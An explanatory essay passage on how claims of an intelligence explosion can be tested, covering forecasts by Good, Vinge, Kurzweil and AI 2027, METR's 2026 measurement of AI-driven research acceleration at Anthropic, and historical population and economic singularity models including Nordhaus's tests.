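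Good's 1965 paper went some way toward meeting this standard by predicting that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. The modern example in the table is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within about a year. El Louadi dismisses it as speculative extrapolation, but Ord lists one of its companion papers among recent attempts to model an intelligence explosion mathematically.

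| | Good | Vinge | Kurzweil | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined outcome | For the machine, not the explosion | Partly: superhuman intelligence | Changes between books | Yes, in stages |
| Date | By 2000 | 2005 to 2030 | About 2045 | 2027 |
| Probability | Above 50 percent for the machine | None, but "surprised" if outside the range | None | Ranges in companion papers |
| Resolution rule | None | None | None | None for outsiders |
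| Model with estimated parameters | None | None | Growth curves fitted to past data | Yes, partly from judgement |

Good's forecast can be scored because it had a date and a rough probability. The machine wasn't built by that date, an outcome to which Good had given less than a 50 percent chance. Someone who had given the machine a 10 percent chance would have given that outcome 90 percent, and so would score better. The missed date doesn't refute Good's forecast, since he left room for being wrong, and it doesn't affect his separate claim that an explosion would follow once such a machine existed.

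Vinge's range of dates has not ended yet. He gave no rule for deciding whether his prediction came true, so people could already argue about whether AI that outperforms experts in many fields, but not all, counts as superhuman. Kurzweil gives the clearest date, but his definition of the event is the least stable. *AI 2027* meets the most criteria, but many of its stages concern the speed of research inside a company, which outsiders can't check. It also describes a long chain of specific events. The whole chain is less probable than any one event in it, so one wrong detail would be little evidence against the rest.

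### What can be tested now, later and never

Several parts of the claim can be tested now. AI companies can measure how much AI speeds up their research, how long each generation of models takes to develop, and how much more effort each improvement requires. They could also test the whole self-improvement loop on a small scale by giving AI agents a fixed supply of chips, letting them improve a small model for ten generations without human help, and recording each generation's gains and duration. Steadily shrinking gains would be evidence against an explosion driven by software alone. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers said beforehand how large a drop would count against the claim, and if they repeated the experiment with larger models, since small ones may behave differently.

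Other parts of the claim can only be tested later. Nobody can directly test whether progress accelerates without people until AI does all the research, or check the predictions for 2030 or 2045 before those dates. People could test the strong event-horizon claim, that the world after superhuman minds is completely unknowable, by writing down predictions about that world today. If these later turned out to be much better than chance, the claim would be false. The statement that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people cannot be tested at any date unless its supporters choose a scale for measuring intelligence.

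No observation can refute the belief that a singularity will come someday, or that progress will someday level off. Measurements also could not confirm that AI was heading for a literal infinity.

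## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

As long as people still run AI research, evaluators can measure how much AI speeds them up. A single measurement can show that part of the feedback loop exists. Judging whether the loop could run away takes several measurements, because that depends on how the speed-up changes over time.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement so far comes from METR, which has tested models for several AI companies. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed employees about fifteen times. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice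 as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic. If the pace doubled, for example, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old pace. METR is confident that the extra speed did not come from faster growth in the company's training computing power. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

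People still direct the work in this form of recursive self-improvement. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. METR judged that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life". METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has limited confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

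### How METR computed the factor

The factor of two is based partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which includes models it has never released. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

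Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier estimate published with one of Anthropic's smaller models. Someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of them fit the data about equally well. This is an example of the problem of scale, because the size of the estimated acceleration depends on which difficulty scale is used.

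Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speedup factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The difference may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. However, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects.

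### Why a twelvefold gain counted for little

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal Slack polls, where users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji and could only guess what they would have achieved without AI.

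Even if a twelvefold speedup is measured accurately, it could make research progress only about twice as fast. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, such as coding, and the other half goes to waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next, which AI doesn't speed up. A project that used to take 100 days would now take 50 days plus about 4, making it 1.85 times as fast. If AI made the coding instantaneous, the project would still take 50 days.

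People also tend to mistake speed for value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. An engineer who builds ten tools in the time one used to take has probably built the most useful one first, so the other nine add less value. METR sees tentative reasons to think even the lower figures are too high.

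A controlled experiment would avoid these guesses by having developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. METR began a new one in August 2025 but by February 2026 considered its results unreliable (METR, 2026). A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and recruiting gets harder as AI becomes more useful. If those who gain most from AI stay away, the experiment underestimates the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part.

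### What readers cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measurements, forecasts for future models and details of the bottlenecks. Readers can follow the argument from index scores, but they can't check how METR arrived at 80 percent or why it expects no bottleneck. The redactions therefore make it harder to judge whether the acceleration will continue than whether it has happened.

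Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz suspects the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

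### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is based on the number of lines of code and not their quality.

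In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa calculated what the eightfold figure would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of the share of time that coding used to take. If coding took half the researcher's time, output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The other models Kwa tried also gave multipliers above 2. These estimates are for one researcher's output, and the company's progress would rise by less if experiments had to wait for chips.

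Anthropic also asks each new model to make the same small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The company warns against treating these figures as speed-ups of real training, because they depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. Still, on this narrow task with a clear score, AI went from roughly matching a skilled person's result to far exceeding it within a year.

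In a more ambitious test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Solutions were scored by how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

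AI is weakest at choosing what to work on, and Anthropic's evidence on this is mixed. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong choice about what to do next, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the human's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from many small steps, so a model with poor judgement about research directions could still speed up research a great deal. It also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because there is so much more code.

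### Time horizons and an earlier acceleration

Time horizons offer a measure from outside the company. According to Anthropic's June article, the length of software task that AI completes half the time was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR titled its November report on the subject *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

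Super-exponential growth would produce a shrinking doubling time, but the doubling time began to shrink before AI was doing much research. Epoch AI dates a 40 percent acceleration in time horizons to October 2024, when Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code. On Epoch's own index, the pace rose by 90 percent in April 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with companies' greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Human researchers therefore appear to have nearly doubled the pace once already by changing their methods.

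That kind of change can also favour some tests over others. In another analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none, although there was too little early data to rule one out. Recent training has concentrated on tasks that a computer can mark, and most tests contain the same kind of task. AI work that passes a test can also be much less useful in practice. According to a March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular coding test.

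The choice of models also affects the apparent trend. Anthropic's article illustrates the trend with three Claude models, released about a year apart, that could do tasks of about 4 minutes, an hour and a half, and 12 hours. The time horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second, so these three models alone suggest that growth slowed. Three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, but they show how easily a weak starting model can change the result.

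### Company thresholds as definitions

Some AI companies' safety policies define in testable terms what it means for AI to speed up research. They set a level of research ability at which the company should take stronger precautions, so the company has to decide beforehand what counts as reaching it.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and the company has compared its progress with a twofold speedup. Its public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that the company might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's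 conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed. McCandlish did not say whether Anthropic agreed, but promised a report on where the company stands.

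The disagreement shows the limits of a definition based on a single number. If the threshold refers to the total pace, a factor of 2 meets it, but if it refers only to the part that AI causes, METR's central figures give 1.8, which is just short. The estimate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so it can't settle the question under either reading. The answer also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison.

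In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one way for AI to reach the highest threshold for self-improvement was to produce an improvement the size of a new model generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Doubling the 2024 pace would fall well short of this threshold. The definition is closer to the idea of an intelligence explosion because it uses generation time and requires the faster pace to last, which excludes a single lucky jump.

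Thresholds also need good evidence, and METR criticised the evidence in an earlier Anthropic risk report, published in February 2026. That report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey with too few people and coarse answer options, and it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI could do all of it. Six months later, METR was measuring this kind of speedup at Anthropic.

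### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. One way to interpret this figure is through Yudkowsky's chain reaction, which sustains itself if each improvement sets off at least one more. If the loop is five times too weak, each improvement sets off only 0.2 more, for a total of 1.25 improvements for each one people make. If it is ten times too weak, the total is 1.11. AI would then speed up research by 11 to 25 percent, and no more than that unless the loop became stronger.

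The same arithmetic also gives the strength of the feedback loop from a measured speed-up. If AI multiplies the pace of progress by a factor f, each improvement sets off 1 − 1/f further improvements. The table applies this formula to METR's figures, assuming that AI causes 80 percent of the acceleration.

| Total pace, compared with before | Pace due to AI alone | Further improvements set off by each one | How many times too weak |
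|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 0.07 | 13.5 |
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 1.6 |

On this reading, METR's central estimate implies that the loop is about half as strong as it would need to be, which is still considerably stronger than Naam's range allows. The low end of what METR considers unsurprising, 1.3, is close to Naam's more generous figure. The November findings therefore make a five- to tenfold shortfall less likely but don't rule it out.

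Any such multiple depends on the choice of axes. The row for 1.1 uses the same index scores as METR's main result but a different assumption about the difficulty of the tasks, and in that row the loop is more than 13 times too weak. A measure such as the length of tasks, which doubles every few months, would give yet another multiple.

The choice of data is also open to objection. Calculations of the loop's strength made in September could not include the scores of Anthropic's newest internal models, which make a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump. Estimates from earlier in the year were lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in early 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at 1.4x at the start of the year and about 1.6x by the time of writing.

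A more basic difficulty is that the chain-reaction arithmetic describes the loop at one moment, and the loop's strength may change. If better models are also better at speeding up research, a loop that is half as strong as it needs to be today could cross the threshold later. If the easy gains come first, the loop could weaken. Some of the gains attributed to AI in this arithmetic may also depend on other inputs. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year in the period Tadepalli studied, and the computing power they used grew as well. AI's speed-up came on top of that growth, and AI would have to replace that growth before it could sustain the loop by itself.

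### A boost, a steady climb or a runaway

A doubled pace is compatible with very different futures. The table divides progress on Anthropic's index into blocks, each equal to the gain from October 2023 to October 2025, and shows how many months each block takes.

| Block of progress | One-off boost | Steady growth at the new pace | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| To October 2025 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| To October 2026 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
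| Next block | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Block after that | 24 | 12 | 3 |

METR has measured only the first two rows, which are the same in every column. In the first case, a new training method or a wave of hiring, for example, produced one year of faster progress, and the old pace then returns. In the second, AI has permanently doubled the pace. If equal gains on the index represent equal percentage gains in capability, this is ordinary exponential growth at a higher rate. In the third, each block takes half as long as the last, as in the series of doublings that Ord simplified from Solomonoff's work, and the formula reaches infinity in October 2027.

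The next block would be complete by April 2027 in a runaway of this kind, but only half complete with steady growth. A milder runaway, in which each block took 10 percent less time than the one before, would be much harder to detect. The next block would take about 11 months instead of 12, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. Distinguishing such a runaway from steady growth would probably take several more years of measurements, unless someone found a more precise method.

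Other estimates of AI's effect on research have also risen during 2026, but they don't form a single trend because they measure different things. The 1.6 in *My picture of the present in AI* is for the speed of engineering work, Kwa's 2.8 is for the output of individual researchers, and METR's 2 is for the rate at which models improve. A useful series would repeat one method on the same kind of task at regular intervals.

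A rising factor would still not show that AI was accelerating its own development if the company kept adding people and chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the acceleration, but that computing power could still have been growing. To isolate the feedback loop, researchers would have to hold human effort and computing power fixed, or at least estimate how much progress the additional staff and chips had produced. Anthropic gave METR some of the necessary data, including headcount, training computing power and past improvements in algorithms, but the resulting estimates of algorithmic progress are among the redacted material.

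The time between model generations would provide a separate check. Anthropic told METR about three unreleased models, whose training runs finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. These dates are close together, but they don't show whether each model helped to build the next or the company trained them side by side. To tell, one would need to know when most employees got access to each model, which is when it could begin to speed up their work, and when work on its successor began. METR used the access dates to place unreleased models on its timeline. Companies could publish both dates without describing how they trained the models.

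They could also report how often AI makes an important contribution without help, and how much human work and computing power an improvement of a fixed size takes. If a team of constant size, with a constant supply of chips, needed 12 months for one such improvement, 9 for the next and 7 for the one after, that would be good evidence that the loop was sustaining its own acceleration, at least for now. If the same team needed 12 months, then 13, then 15, the company's faster overall progress would have to be coming from its new employees and chips.

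## Long-run trends and economic data as evidence

Measurements inside AI companies cover only a few years. Some writers look for a runaway process in much longer records of population, inventions and economic output. A forecast based on one of these records put a singularity on an exact date, which has now passed.

### The population singularity of November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They collected 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years and found that this formula fitted them well:

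N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The bracket is the time left until 13 November 2026, so the formula gives an infinite population on that day. The formula's typical error was about 7 percent, and the researchers put the uncertainty in the date at five and a half years either way.

Their explanation was that crowding harms most animals, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural hazards. They therefore assumed that the percentage growth rate rises with the population, which corresponds to a returns exponent r of about 2 in the equation dA/dt = kA^r.

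The table compares the formula's results with actual mid-year populations. For the last year, the comparison is with a projection from the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.2 |

The formula underestimated the population for three decades. According to International Business Times UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), its figures were closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and the real population fell below the curve only around 1993. But the forecast's failure was visible in the growth rate decades earlier. The formula requires growth to speed up from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3 percent in 1993, whereas real growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the early 1960s and was back to about 1.5 percent by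 1993.

Von Foerster and his colleagues' prediction of an infinite population failed because families had fewer children. As child mortality fell and incomes and education rose, the global birth rate dropped to less than half its 1960 level. Food production kept up with population, as they had expected, but better technology no longer led to faster population growth. Their prediction had assumed that growth would continue as it had for two thousand years, and they recommended limiting families to just over two children.

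Even the two-thousand-year trend may not have been a single trend. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted curves to population data going back to 10,000 BCE. The curve that fits the years before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130. Around 1700, at the start of the Industrial Revolution, population switched to a much steeper curve that reaches infinity in 2030. A forecaster in 1700 with perfect data would have predicted a date 1,100 years later than the one the steeper curve gives.

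Yakovenko replaces the infinite population with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. This forecast also extrapolates a curve, and it may soon prove wrong. The Census Bureau, which builds its projections from births, deaths and migration in each country, expects 9 billion people by 2039 and a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits world economic output from the year 1 to 1973 with a curve that reaches infinity in about 2006. The curve implies output of $493 trillion in 2000, measured in 1990 prices, which is more than ten times the actual figure.

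These failures show that a formula can fit centuries of data and still be useless for predicting the next few decades, because a good fit doesn't show that the cause of the growth will last. They are weaker evidence about whether feedback in AI research would fail. Population growth slowed because richer people chose to have fewer children, whereas a richer AI company can buy more chips and run more copies of its systems. Limits such as the supply of chips and the difficulty of finding new ideas may still stop this feedback sooner than falling fertility slowed population growth. A feedback loop can also have enormous effects before it breaks. World population, for example, has grown about 14-fold since the 1690s.

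### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil bases his law of accelerating returns on the idea that people use the tools from one stage of technology to build the next. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then rapid growth, then a levelling off. But he thinks that when one technology nears its limits, a new one replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so the overall trend continues.

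Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart of milestones in *The Singularity Is Near*, running from the origin of life through the first mammals, agriculture and printing to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line sloping down towards the present.

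Critics object first to the choice of events. Kurzweil counts the telephone and the personal computer as separate milestones but gives only a few points to thousands of generations of improvements to stone tools. People know more about recent inventions and can more easily tell them apart, so almost any list they write will be more crowded towards the present.

The logarithmic axes make the pattern look tidier than it is. The period from 10 to 100 years ago takes up as much space as the period from 1 to 10 billion years ago, and a milestone can be off by a factor of two and still look close to the line. The axes don't create the acceleration, though, since evenly spaced events would make a flat line on the same chart.

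Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, pointed out that a chart of the shrinking gaps between major events always puts the singularity at "now". Suppose a historian lists events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, and so on, with each gap half as long as the one before. The gaps shrink to nothing when the historian draws the chart. A historian in 1900 would have included railways, the telegraph and other recent inventions that a modern list might combine or leave out, so the gaps would have shrunk to nothing in 1900.

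Kurzweil answered the complaint about cherry-picking by plotting 15 lists of key events from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. All of them show the same acceleration. This is a good answer to that complaint, but not to Kelly, because people alive at about the same time wrote all 15 lists and probably share a bias towards recent events. Lists written in 1700 or 1900 would be a better test. If events in those lists also crowded towards the time of writing, the pattern would be better evidence of bias than of real acceleration.

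Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had collected many of these lists, drew the opposite conclusion from them. He argued that exponential growth in nature is usually the early part of an S-curve, and that his 28 milestones fitted an S-curve that was steepest around the end of the twentieth century. The exponential curve predicted further milestones of similar importance by about 2009 and 2015, while the S-curve predicted the next one only around 2033. Modis later argued that the milestones the exponential curve predicted had not appeared.

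His test is more useful than the chart because either result was possible. But it depends on a judgement about what counts as a milestone, which was also the problem with Kurzweil's list. Someone could choose the 2012 breakthrough in neural networks or the arrival of capable chatbots ten years later. An S-curve is also hard to distinguish from an exponential before it bends, so earlier data can't reliably show when the bend will come.

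Kelly's objection also doesn't affect Kurzweil's date of 2045, because he got it from the falling price of computing, which people can measure without choosing milestones. But cheaper computing doesn't by itself establish how quickly intelligence will grow.

### Two readings of economic history

The economist Michael Kremer gave the population curve a firmer basis in 1993. In his model, each person has the same chance of thinking of something useful, and everyone can use the result, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. Better technology supports more people, so while most people live near subsistence, population growth speeds up as the population rises. Once incomes are high enough, people have fewer children and the acceleration ends.

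Kremer tested this with a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated populations that had been connected by land. If larger populations produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans renewed contact around 1500. As predicted, Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. On Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, the inhabitants had died out. This is better evidence than a fitted curve because it tests the proposed cause. But the comparison covers only five regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

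Kremer's model also suggests why AI might restart the old acceleration. In the past, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Falling birth rates broke that loop. If AI can do research, companies could use extra output to build more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output again. Tom Davidson made this argument in 2021 and considered whether AI could lead to explosive growth, which he defined as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year.

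The researcher Ben Garfinkel replied that population estimates for the distant past are too unreliable to show a steady acceleration. He argues that the estimates fit a single speed-up around the Industrial Revolution about as well. Yakovenko's switch to a different curve around 1700 supports that reading, although he also finds some acceleration before then.

The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a series of jumps. In a 2000 paper, he fitted three periods of exponential growth to two million years of estimated world output.

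| Main activity | Doubling time of output | Speed-up over the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Hanson's industrial curve eventually approaches a doubling time of 6.3 years, which would require growth of more than 11 percent a year. If another jump multiplied that pace by 144 to 246, the world economy would double every 9 to 16 days. But the actual world economy grows by 3 or 4 percent a year and takes about twenty years to double, so the same jump would give a doubling time of one to two months.

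Three periods contain only two transitions, which are too few to estimate the size of the next jump or to be confident that there will be one. Hanson himself wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new period within a century. His economic model of machine intelligence, published a year later, gives much slower growth than extrapolating the past jumps does. In the model, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent, roughly the rate at which computing improves, so output doubles every two years. This would still transform the world, but the difference shows how much the forecast depends on whether one extrapolates past jumps or models what machines would do.

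Kremer's and Hanson's accounts also lead to different predictions from similar data. If growth followed Kremer's smooth accelerating curve, it should have kept speeding up after 1960, but it didn't. Hanson's account allows long periods of steady growth, which is closer to what happened, but that steady growth gives no warning of the next jump.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, made the most explicit attempt to test the idea with economic data. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* circulated from 2015 and appeared in a journal in 2021. He defined a singularity as economic growth above 20 percent a year and looked for signs of two mechanisms that could cause it.

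The demand-side mechanism depends on what people buy. Suppose computing gets better and cheaper very quickly while haircuts hardly change. If people then spend a growing share of their income on computing, average growth rises towards the rate in the computing sector. If they spend a shrinking share on it, the slow sectors dominate and growth falls. Nordhaus found slight evidence of the second pattern in US data, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percent a year. Even in the favourable case, the economy could never grow faster than its fastest sector, so this mechanism can't produce runaway growth.

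The supply-side mechanism can speed up growth if information capital, such as computers and software, can replace labour. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, meaning that they are good substitutes, cheap capital gradually takes over production. Output then becomes roughly proportional to the amount of capital, and part of that output pays for more capital. For example, if each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year and the economy reinvests a quarter of this, the capital stock grows by 10 percent a year. If technology then doubles what each dollar of capital produces, that growth rate rises to 20 percent.

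In Nordhaus's simulation, capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades and becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also soar, because the economy becomes enormous even though labour's share of it is tiny. Output never becomes infinite, because technology in this model improves at a fixed rate regardless of output. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) adds feedback from output to technology. A larger economy produces more data, which improves automation and enlarges the economy further. If technology depends on output in this way, output becomes infinite in finite time.

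Nordhaus derived five tests for the supply-side mechanism and a sixth for progress that official statistics might miss. His data ran to about 2015.

| Test | Nordhaus's result | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous | Elasticity close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1 percent a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
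| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | Strong growth in software and other intellectual property, but not in computers |
| Statistics are hiding rapid productivity growth | Negative | No broad acceleration in industries that use information technology |

He then extended the two positive trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. At the existing rate, capital would reach that share in 2100, give or take 20 years. The other trend would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

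The elasticity of substitution is the most important test in Nordhaus's model, but it is also the one for which the data provide the least evidence. It may also be less decisive than he thought. *Data-Driven Automation* shows that growth can run away as machines take over more tasks, even if capital and labour are poor substitutes at today's level of automation. The capital-output test could even give the wrong result, because output may rise faster than capital if each machine becomes far more productive.

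A more basic problem with extending the trends is that a singularity might not begin with gradual change, as it does in the simulation. AI that suddenly became able to do most work would change capital's share much faster than the trend from 2000 to 2015. Nordhaus's dates are therefore good evidence against a singularity that was already building slowly across the economy, but weak evidence about one that begins with a later breakthrough.

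### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Productivity growth has risen since Nordhaus wrote. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour in US businesses outside farming has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. The 3.6 percent in the headline is an annualised figure for one quarter, and such figures are volatile. Growth over the full year to the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent. Growth over the year to the third quarter of 2025 was 1.9 percent, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put annualised growth in that quarter alone at 4.9 percent.

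Economists disagree about how much of this comes from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, quoted in Fortune (2026), sees a productivity revival and thinks AI is moving from experiments to "structural utility". But he has found only a small group of companies that use AI agents to automate whole processes. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, argues that AI's effect on overall productivity will be disappointing and that the investment boom is a bubble. The timing isn't clear evidence that AI is the cause, since the period of faster growth begins three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic's disruption.

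Capital's share of income has risen further. Labour's share of output fell from 53.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, leaving capital with about 47 percent. At the rate Nordhaus used, 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would reach 80 percent in about 70 years, almost exactly the date he gave. At the pace of the last three quarters it would take about 31 years, but three quarters are too few to establish a new trend. The rise may also have causes other than AI. Nordhaus suspected that housing and measurement errors explained part of the earlier increase.

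Investment in computing has changed most. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. This spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is $755 billion. The 2026 figure equals about 2.4 percent of US output, compared with a peak of roughly 1.5 percent in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. The comparison is approximate, because the companies spend some of the money abroad and some on things like warehouses.

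Wachter and Wachter argue that such spending makes sense only if the companies expect large profits. They calculate that AI could add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total US economic growth by 2030. The highest figure averages about 12 percent a year over four years. Adding ordinary growth still leaves that average below Nordhaus's threshold, although growth in a single year could exceed it. If investors are rational, the calculation shows what they expect, but they could be wrong, as telecommunications investors badly were in the 1990s. For now, much of AI's visible contribution to the economy comes from building data centres. AI investment accounted for about a fifth of US growth in the year to the end of 2025.

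The most systematic update is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, in which Brynjolfsson's group builds on Nordhaus's tests. It follows 12 US indicators and compares each with the range expected from its pre-2020 history. In July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. Growth in output and productivity was among the neutral indicators, and the researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

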